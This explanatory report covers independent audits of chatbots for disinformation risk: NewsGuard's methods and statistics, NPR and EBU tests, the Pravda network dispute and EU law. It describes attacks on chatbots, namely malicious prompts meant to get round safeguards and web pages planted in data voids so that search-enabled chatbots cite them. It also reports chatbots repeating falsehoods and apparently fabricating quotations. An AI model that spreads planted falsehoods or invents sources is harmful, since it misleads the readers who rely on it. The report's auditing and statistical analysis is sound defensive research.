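# Independent auditing of generative AI for disinformation risk, and the legal powers it needs

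## What is an independent audit of a chatbot, and what is disinformation risk?

An independent audit of a chatbot is a systematic test by people who do not work for the company that offers it. The auditors choose a set of questions or requests, put them to the chatbot, compare the answers with a standard they fixed in advance, and publish how often the answers fell short. Most auditors see only the answers, as any user would. Judging a system only by its answers to chosen inputs is called black-box testing.

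These tests matter more as people turn to chatbots for news. About one in ten American adults do so at least sometimes, and 15% of news consumers under 25 worldwide do so every week, according to surveys cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The same content spread without that intent is misinformation. The EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation uses a slightly different definition, in which the content must be capable of causing public harm and the motive can be either economic gain or a wish to deceive. In practice, disinformation is hard to distinguish from misinformation. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) merged the two categories in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*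 because intent is rarely clear from the content alone. Establishing intent takes evidence about the producer's goals, incentives and coordination with others.

A chatbot that repeats a Kremlin story to a curious user has no motive of its own, though whoever planted the story had one. Most audits therefore measure false content. The "disinformation" in "disinformation risk" refers to where the content came from or what a user plans to do with it.

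### Three risks that need different tests

The most familiar risk is that a chatbot repeats falsehoods to people who ask in good faith. The American broadcaster NPR tested for this in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), working with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. One question, for example, was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise, and across all 30 questions they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. A common measure of this risk is the false-claim rate, the share of test answers that repeat a claim known to be false. Auditors count refusals separately.

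A chatbot can also cite propaganda outlets, whether or not its answer is false. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that tracks extremism and state propaganda. It collected 300 responses about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of them cited sources attributable to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for prompts that demanded evidence for a fixed pro-Russian view. In one case, ChatGPT cited verified sources on alleged war crimes alongside an article by the Russian state outlet RT that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted.

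A count of citations to state-aligned sources is weaker evidence of harm than a count of false answers, because such a source is sometimes the right one to cite. The Russian foreign ministry, for example, is the right source for what the ministry has claimed. But citing these sources and giving false answers seem to be connected, at least for some products. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

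The remaining risk is that a chatbot helps a user deceive other people, by producing deceptive material or aiming it at an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to help set up a sham research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published was apparently the honest work of local staff who did not know who employed them. In August OpenAI had banned accounts promoting another front, the International Burke Institute, as described in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*,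 operators linked to Russia invented the institute as a plausible research body with ChatGPT's help and listed real experts as members without their consent, but few people saw its posts. These campaigns show that the misuse occurs, but their effect on audiences is much less clear.

All of these cases rest on OpenAI's account of its own users, because outsiders cannot see who is using the chatbot. Outsiders can, however, ask the model for propaganda and see whether it complies. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) describes a way to do this across languages. Testers group related fact-checked claims, extract the narrative behind them, and turn it into requests that fit a particular country's disputes. For several models, these requests succeeded more than 80% of the time in every language and location tested. That figure measures how often the models complied, not whether the resulting propaganda would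 persuade anyone.

A refusal can be a good or bad result, depending on the test. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. An auditor would score that as a pass. But a chatbot that refuses to tell a voter whether a rumour is true avoids stating a falsehood without giving the voter the information they need. This is one reason a single "disinformation score" for a chatbot would be hard to interpret.

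### The model and the service

An auditor also has to decide whether to test the model, the service or both. The model is the trained network, and the service is the product that a company builds on it, with its instructions, filters, web search and interface. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) uses ChatGPT as its example of such a system, which adds a user interface, moderation tools and specific workflows to a model.

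Suzgun and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports and put them to the same models with web search on and then off. On the questions about the US and Canada, the models got 89–97% right with search and 51–61% without it. Blind guessing would get 20%. Out of 25 questions a day, xAI's Grok 4 got fewer than one wrong with search and about twelve wrong without it. The network was identical in both conditions, so Grok 4's accuracy can't be stated without specifying what is attached to it.

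Search does not always help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested older models on more than 6,000 political claims. Search greatly improved OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than the standard versions did without it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that as leading chatbots adopted live search, their non-responses fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while the rate at which they repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames the move to search. That is plausible, but the models also changed during that year, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of search as well as testing the same model with and without it.

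Even Suzgun and colleagues did not test quite the same product that most people use. They sent their queries through the providers' programming interfaces (APIs), and a consumer app may give the model different instructions. Services also change quickly. For example, the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary in its Bing search engine.

### Who does the auditing

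The provider, the company that offers the model or service, runs internal tests and decides which results to publish. In a commissioned audit, the provider selects and pays an outside firm to do the audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to have one every year. In a third-party audit, the provider neither pays the auditor nor has a contract with them.

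The term "independent audit" has no settled meaning, which causes confusion. *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, points out that the Digital Services Act reserves the phrase "independent audits" for audits that companies commission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "third-party" auditors with deep access to company secrets, and its definition allows the company to pay them. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) excludes contractors but includes regulators, who have legal powers that a newspaper lacks. A provider that announces that an independent audit has cleared its chatbot may have paid for that audit, so it is worth checking.

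Third-party auditors in the strict sense include university teams such as Suzgun's, campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch, newsrooms such as NPR and rating firms such as NewsGuard. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models, are a borderline case. Only the provider can give the access needed to look inside a model, and Brundage and colleagues note that providers typically give it through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator who signs such a contract may still be honest and expert, but is no longer a third party in the strict sense.

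### Why test from outside industry and government

Providers know their systems best and can test things that nobody else can reach, but they also choose what to publish. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They add that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. These problems can arise without bad faith, because members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts.

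Paying an outside firm solves only part of the problem, since the firm also wants next year's contract. Hartmann and colleagues cite Wirecard, a German company whose business model was fraudulent. Commercial auditors had examined it several times, but journalists exposed the fraud. This analogy from finance is limited evidence about AI audits. Their other example, the Gender Shades study, is closer. Researchers with only black-box access, the same access a paying customer has, tested commercial face-recognition tools. They found demographic differences in performance that the US standards agency NIST had failed to measure in its regular tests. Several of the tools later improved for Black women.

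Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility for this job, which is one reason not to simply give them more staff and leave it to them. In disputes over disinformation, the state is also often a party. An official body that graded chatbots' answers about a war or an election would be ruling on political speech, and providers would have good reason to make their chatbots agree with it.

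Recent American cases show how quickly judgements about truth can lead to conflict with the state, even when private bodies make them. NewsGuard is suing the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly sides with NewsGuard, traces the conflict to the broadcaster Newsmax's anger at its rating. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that an appeals court has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that the agency's investigation and an advertising-merger settlement caused the firm. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* covers a separate case, in which a judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy. The judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully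 targeted people for protected viewpoints and for work on content moderation.

### Who decides what is false?

An obvious objection is that the auditors have taken on a job that people don't trust governments to do, because every test of false claims requires someone to decide what is true.

Even when the facts are fairly clear, an auditor and a chatbot company can report different failure rates because they grade answers differently. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as successful debunks. Google objected to the method in general, saying that many "failed" responses offered useful context and links and that the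 questions were unlike normal use.

Sources can also disagree on plain factual questions. One of the BBC Hindi articles that Suzgun and colleagues used gave the Indian share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave it as 10–12%. The answer key used the BBC figure, so a model that accurately repeated the maritime reports' figure was marked wrong.

Answers about politics are even harder to judge. DeVerna and colleagues used the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, as their standard. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale, and much depends on the difference between "half true" and "mostly true". They also found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite sources with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. They leave open whether this comes from bias in the models or the search engine, or from a link between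 accuracy and political leaning in the media. The pattern held when they used another list of reliability ratings, which is somewhat reassuring but will not satisfy readers who distrust the people who compile such lists.

Tests of the other risks have the same problem. To count propaganda citations, Maristany de las Casas had to decide which outlets belong to the Russian state, including some that hide the connection. The count left out pro-Russian influencers who often amplify RT. The prompts in *Anecdoctoring* are based on claims that fact-checkers have already judged.

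The objection seems strong against rankings of chatbots on contested politics and fairly weak against tests about checkable events, such as who shelled a monastery. Auditors of chatbots could also reduce it by following Amarasinghe and colleagues, who had a senior fact-checker independently re-label a fifth of the social media posts in their sample and included the disagreements in the margin of error. A newsroom's verdict, unlike a ministry's, binds nobody. If auditors publish their questions, answers and key, a critic can rerun the test with a different key, which is a reason to have many auditors who show their work. That argument is somewhat weaker once regulators start to rely on audits, because a private judgement about truth can then have legal consequences.

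### The two European laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to designated services, which are platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally named. These duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Designated services must assess and reduce systemic risks, the law's term for certain kinds of large-scale harm, including harm to elections and civic discourse. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a platform that disregards credible independent evidence of such risks could be in breach of the DSA, so outside audits may carry legal weight.

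The 2024 AI Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models underlying them. According to Kuenzler and Schmid, it mostly sets requirements for how companies develop and deploy AI, while the DSA deals with harmful output after the fact. The AI Act also uses "systemic risk" differently from the DSA, to mean dangers from a model's high capability or widespread use. Under the DSA, researchers approved by the authorities can access some internal data. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right of access to data or models.

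## How do outsiders test whether a chatbot repeats false claims?

NewsGuard has tested leading chatbots on false news claims since July 2024, monthly at first and now quarterly. Anyone with a few chatbot accounts and a spreadsheet could copy the method. Most disputes about the results stem from a choice NewsGuard made at one of the steps.

### How NewsGuard runs its audit

NewsGuard's analysts start with ten false claims from the company's catalogue, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Each claim has to be provably false and spreading online at the time. The claims cover politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands.

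The analysts write three prompts for each of ten claims, so each chatbot receives 30 prompts. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without favouring an answer. A leading prompt presents the claim as true and asks for details. A malicious prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards.

An analyst then codes each answer as a debunk, a non-response or a repetition. A debunk refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A non-response does neither and says something like "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". A repetition states the claim as fact or passes it on with only a warning to be careful.

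*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a case from June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Posts claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly entering Iran. NewsGuard's analysts looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, which the tracking service Flightradar24 confirmed. Six days after the claim appeared, the analysts asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

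The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site that NewsGuard itself rates at 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness had both spread the false story. A chatbot that relied only on highly rated outlets could therefore still have repeated it.

### The trade-off between refusing and erring

The table shows the editions for which NewsGuard or the press has published overall figures. The last column gives repetitions as a share of all answers, excluding non-responses.

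| Edition | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated, leaving out non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | – | – | – |

NewsGuard (2025) presented the change between the two Augusts as a near doubling of the false-claim rate. The figures support that, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting month. In the first audit, in July 2024, the chatbots repeated the claim in 90 of 300 answers, or 30%, as MediaPost reported in *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. Measured from that month, the rise is five percentage points.

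Debunks also increased, from 51% in August 2024 to 65% in August 2025. Chatbots that had declined to answer in 2024 were answering in 2025, and some of those answers were right. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts both repetitions and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got much worse or much better over the year therefore depends on how bad it is to refuse.

If a non-response does some fraction *w* of the harm of a repeated falsehood, the chatbots' rough harm score is 18 + 31*w* for August 2024 and 35 for August 2025. The two scores are equal when *w* is about 0.55, so someone who thinks a non-response is more than about half as bad as a false answer should conclude that the chatbots improved.

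The right value of *w* surely depends on the prompt, since a refusal fails a curious voter but is the right answer to a propagandist. NewsGuard has no published category for a proper refusal. If a chatbot declines to write a propaganda article but doesn't also call the claim false, NewsGuard seems to count that as a non-response, which adds to the fail rate.

Some critics object to using leading and malicious prompts at all. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that real users include people looking to confirm what they already believe and people who want to produce propaganda at scale. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt but a weaker reason to average the results, because the combined rate doesn't show how often the chatbot repeats false claims to either a curious reader or a propagandist.

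The more recent editions are harder to compare. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for January across 11 chatbots, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was not among the ten tested in August 2025. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but the public page gives no rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report. A July 2026 audit of pro-China claims found a rate of 24% in English. That figure excludes the malicious prompts, so it does not show that chatbots have improved since January.

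### What 30 answers can show

In September 2025 NewsGuard published scores for named chatbots for the first time, using its August results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Google's Gemini in 16.67% and Inflection's Pi in 56.67%. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so these rates correspond to 3, 5 and 17 answers.

Such a score is an estimate of how often the chatbot would fail over a much larger set of similar prompts. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest textbook formula gives Claude a range from −0.7% to 20.7%, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better for small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

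[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Claude, *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 30, which gives an interval from about 3.5% to 25.6%, centred at 14.5%. Gemini's interval runs from about 7% to 34%. The two overlap so much that the audit can't show which chatbot is better.

The audit can distinguish a very good chatbot from a very bad one, but it can't rank chatbots with similar failure rates. Claude and Gemini had eight failures between them. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 5–3 about 70% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between failure rates of 10% and 16.7% would take roughly 400 independent answers from each chatbot. By contrast, Pi's interval runs from 39% to 73% and lies entirely above Claude's.

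A check that finds no false items could still have missed some. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle misleading content, annotators manually checked 150 items and found none that were verifiably false, but the Wilson interval for the rate of false items extends to 2.5%.

These intervals assume that the 30 answers are independent, but answers about the same claim are related. The three prompts about the cargo plane all depend on what the chatbot finds about that plane, so if it gets one wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same claim were 0.5, the 30 answers would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and Claude's interval would widen to about 2% to 34%. An auditor with time for 30 prompts would learn more about the overall rate by testing 30 claims with one prompt each.

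Averaging the scores of all the chatbots only partly smooths out monthly swings, because they all face the same ten claims. If a month's claims are hard, every score rises. The average fell from 30% to 18% between July and August 2024, which suggests that these swings can be large, since the whole industry is unlikely to have improved that much in a month. The "doubling" in the following year was only slightly larger than that drop.

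Chatbots also vary their answers to the same prompt. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, measured this by putting each of 13 prompts to four separate instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Two instances of the same chatbot disagreed about whether to support the false claim 3–4% of the time for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, although some gave outdated or inconsistent answers.

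### Why NPR's results looked better

NPR published its test with NewsGuard in August 2026 and wrote in the headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". A month earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in about a quarter of their English answers. Differences in how the two tests were designed probably explain most of the apparent conflict.

NPR checked whether each answer opened by correcting the claim or the premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%. They debunked it about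 three-quarters of the time, so nearly a fifth of the answers must have been muddled.

NewsGuard has no muddled category and counts an answer that repeats a false story but adds a caution as a repetition. NPR's muddled answers and complete failures together made up about a quarter of its results, close to NewsGuard's 24%. Neither figure includes malicious prompts, but the tests differed in other ways, so the match may be partly luck. NPR tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, while NewsGuard's 11 included weaker performers such as Mistral's and You.com's. Some of NPR's stories were also more than six months old when it ran the test in mid-July, so fact-checkers had had time to publish.

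NPR's main addition was a comparison with ordinary search engines. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%, about twice the chatbots' rate. One good link was enough for a page to pass, so the standard was not especially harsh. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the overall failure rate.

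The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They left the narratives unchallenged more often than the links did, although they still debunked most of them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to debunk the claim, but they appeared for fewer than 15 questions. Someone searching on Bing might reasonably trust the summary less than the links below it, but would need a larger test to know how much less.

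### The same questions in other languages

NewsGuard also ran its audit in seven languages. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. These rates count non-responses as failures, so a chatbot that refused more questions in Russian would look worse in Russian even if it repeated no more falsehoods. The totals do not show how much of the gap between languages comes from refusals. Chatbots also failed more often in English than in French or Italian, so the amount of text available in each language can't fully explain the differences.

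For a cleaner comparison, described in NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in English and Mandarin, leaving out the malicious prompts and counting only repetitions. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's assistant replied that there was no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it replied yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

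The overall gap is about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, which is suggestive, but the gaps for single chatbots are much weaker evidence. NewsGuard wrote that Meta AI was 2.5 times more likely to repeat a falsehood in Mandarin (25%) than in English (10%). Each rate comes from 20 prompts, so that is five answers against two. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The list of products tested is also odd for July 2026, because it includes ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, which Google and xAI had replaced long before. Either the list or part of the test was out of date.

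Lin and Blachez blame the sources available in each language. The results by topic fit this explanation. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and those about the West 20%. International media cover little Taiwanese local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

There is a long argument about whether governments fill such gaps on purpose. It concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish other people's material. The network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Yet hardly anyone seems to read it. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

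In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network's intended audience appeared to be chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The tactic, now called "LLM grooming" after the large language models behind chatbots, is to put so many copies of a false story online that it enters a model's training data or turns up when a chatbot searches the web. In March NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

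Alyukov and colleagues doubted this, so they ran their own test in April and published it in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Their alternative explanation was the "data void", a topic with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. They collected 416 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. About a third of the rest were still not harmless, because they presented Pravda as one side of a set of "conflicting reports".

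Three of the study's prompts concerned well-known Russian claims that major outlets had debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely matched obscure stories that only Pravda sites carried, involving people and places too minor for anyone to have checked. The obscure prompts produced 20 of the Pravda citations, NewsGuard's produced the other 14, and the well-known claims produced none.

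Differences in method explain some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and failed to distinguish repeating a claim from flagging it as disinformation. In its FAQ, NewsGuard says that later replications often differ because companies update their chatbots and new fact-checks appear, and it offers prompts to researchers who ask. It has a point about timing, since The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and switched to the network's posts on a Russian social platform. When an academic retried two of NewsGuard's prompts for UTS (2025), the website of an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims as false, but this doesn't show whether they would have done so earlier.

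Alyukov and colleagues' argument against grooming is weaker than their numbers. They reason that if grooming worked, Pravda citations would appear across all kinds of prompts. But planted pages have little chance against major newsrooms on a famous story, so grooming would succeed on topics nobody else has written about, and that is the pattern the study found. The study is decent evidence that the flood of articles has not drowned out mainstream coverage, but it doesn't show whether Pravda deliberately exploited gaps in that coverage or filled them by accident. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, though they think Pravda's indiscriminate mass translation makes this unlikely in its case.

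Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested whether content deliberately planted in data voids would appear in chatbots' answers. They identified or created 56 data voids, published a single web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted content appeared in 31% of the tests, and in 42% when the page was on an established site or a new one they had manually submitted to search engines. Only about 27% of the answers that cited or used the content carried any warning. Sceptical wording in the question made little difference.

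Planting pages works because of data voids, so grooming and data voids don't seem to be competing explanations. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues also suggests that an attacker may not need millions of articles, but it has three limits. They counted an attack as successful if the answer merely cited or listed the planted page, which is a lower bar than endorsing a falsehood. They also assumed that something had already prompted the user to search for the right obscure term. And they tested live web search, so their results are not evidence that anyone has corrupted a model's training data. The better evidence on training data concerns state media in general. Lin and Blachez cite a study in *Nature* which found that almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing.

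Chatbots also cite Russian outlets other than Pravda. Euronews (2026) reported that the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 narratives from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Gemini was among the chatbots that cited the organisation, which has claimed that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

Publishing fact-checks should help if data voids make chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, as Abu-Fadel reports. Fact-checkers do not choose their subjects at random, so the checked stories may have been easier to reject. Full Fact (2026) also gives reason for caution, because its staff got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after publishing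 fact-checks on the claims they asked about.

The false-claim rate in an audit probably depends as much on how obscure the claims are as on the chatbot. An auditor can raise the rate by choosing stories that nobody has checked, and lower it by choosing famous ones. A realistic mixture would reflect what people actually ask, which only the providers know.

### NewsGuard's commercial interests

NewsGuard sells to the industry it audits. Alongside its audit results, it offers AI companies customised testing and a licence to its database of false claims, and says that its testing has cut failures by two-thirds or more. It has also launched its own chatbot. On the product's page, NewsGuard says that the top chatbots give false information on controversial news a third of the time, and that its own draws only on trustworthy sources.

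A high failure rate is good for NewsGuard's business because it makes rival chatbots look bad and the remedy look necessary. But a company that hopes to sell to chatbot makers also has a reason not to embarrass them. NewsGuard kept the scores anonymous for the first year, saying it did so "to encourage collaboration with the platforms". NewsGuard is not strictly a third party for any audited provider that buys its services.

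In its FAQ, NewsGuard defends its prompts, its failed replications and its early policy of not naming chatbots, but it does not discuss these sales. It argues that every chatbot has the same weaknesses and that naming the worst would distract from them. NewsGuard began naming chatbots in September 2025, when its chief operating officer said the stakes had "grown too high". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that none of the ten companies answered NewsGuard's request for comment on those results.

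A conflict of interest is a reason to check the results, and outsiders have partly done so. In its joint test with NewsGuard, NPR graded the answers itself but used NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks. NPR also reports that Wack's separate audits, on similar claims, found failure rates in a similar range to NewsGuard's. But on the Pravda test, Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate than NewsGuard did, and NewsGuard had not published the prompts that would have let others work out why. Alyukov and colleagues put their own materials in a public archive, and Full Fact prints its questions and model answers in an appendix. NewsGuard could do the same a few months after each audit, once the claims are out of date.

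## How accurate are chatbots on news and elections?

NewsGuard checks whether a chatbot repeats a known falsehood. But most people who ask a chatbot about the news want to know things like who won an election or when they have to register to vote. Some auditors therefore ask ordinary questions and grade everything in the answer. This can catch errors that nobody planted and no fact-checker has catalogued, but grading is harder because the auditor has no single claim to look for.

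### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated one of the largest tests of this kind, and the BBC led it. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked each assistant the same 30 questions, which came from real audiences, and told it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

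The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, and whether each answer separated opinion from fact, gave enough context, and avoided adding a slant that its source did not have. On each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
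| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate as "45% of the time". That overstates the problem, because the 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or irrelevant link. A better measure of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong is the share of answers with significant accuracy issues, which was 20%. This share varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%. Gemini's poor overall score came mostly from its failure to show where its information came from, and without Gemini the 45% would be about 34%.

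Bad sourcing still does harm, because it stops readers from checking an answer and can attribute words to people who never said them. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and altered a third.

The results also varied a lot by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Fast-moving stories were especially hard, partly because the assistants combined articles from different dates. An auditor who asks mostly about breaking news will find a much higher overall rate of significant issues than one who asks about settled facts.

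The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own share of the answers gives a rough measure of progress. The proportion with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, and the interval for that change includes zero. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three assistants between the two rounds, so the assistants may have improved more than these figures suggest.

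All these rates describe products from mid-2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The providers have since replaced both models, so a study like this needs regular updates to stay useful. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

The graders knew the material well but had a stake in the results. A broadcaster's journalist is the best person to judge whether an assistant has garbled that broadcaster's news story. But broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and in the report that presents the grades, they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work.

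### Seven products before the US midterms

Election questions seem easier to grade, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the November 2026 midterms, the American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search. The non-profit's founder published interim results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), which covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and governor.

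The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This is a reasonable way to find out what people ask chatbots when the companies hold the records of real questions, although people may phrase their questions differently in a chat window. The researchers added questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten races. Gardner mentions no matching set for Republicans, so the full collection isn't a neutral sample of what voters ask.

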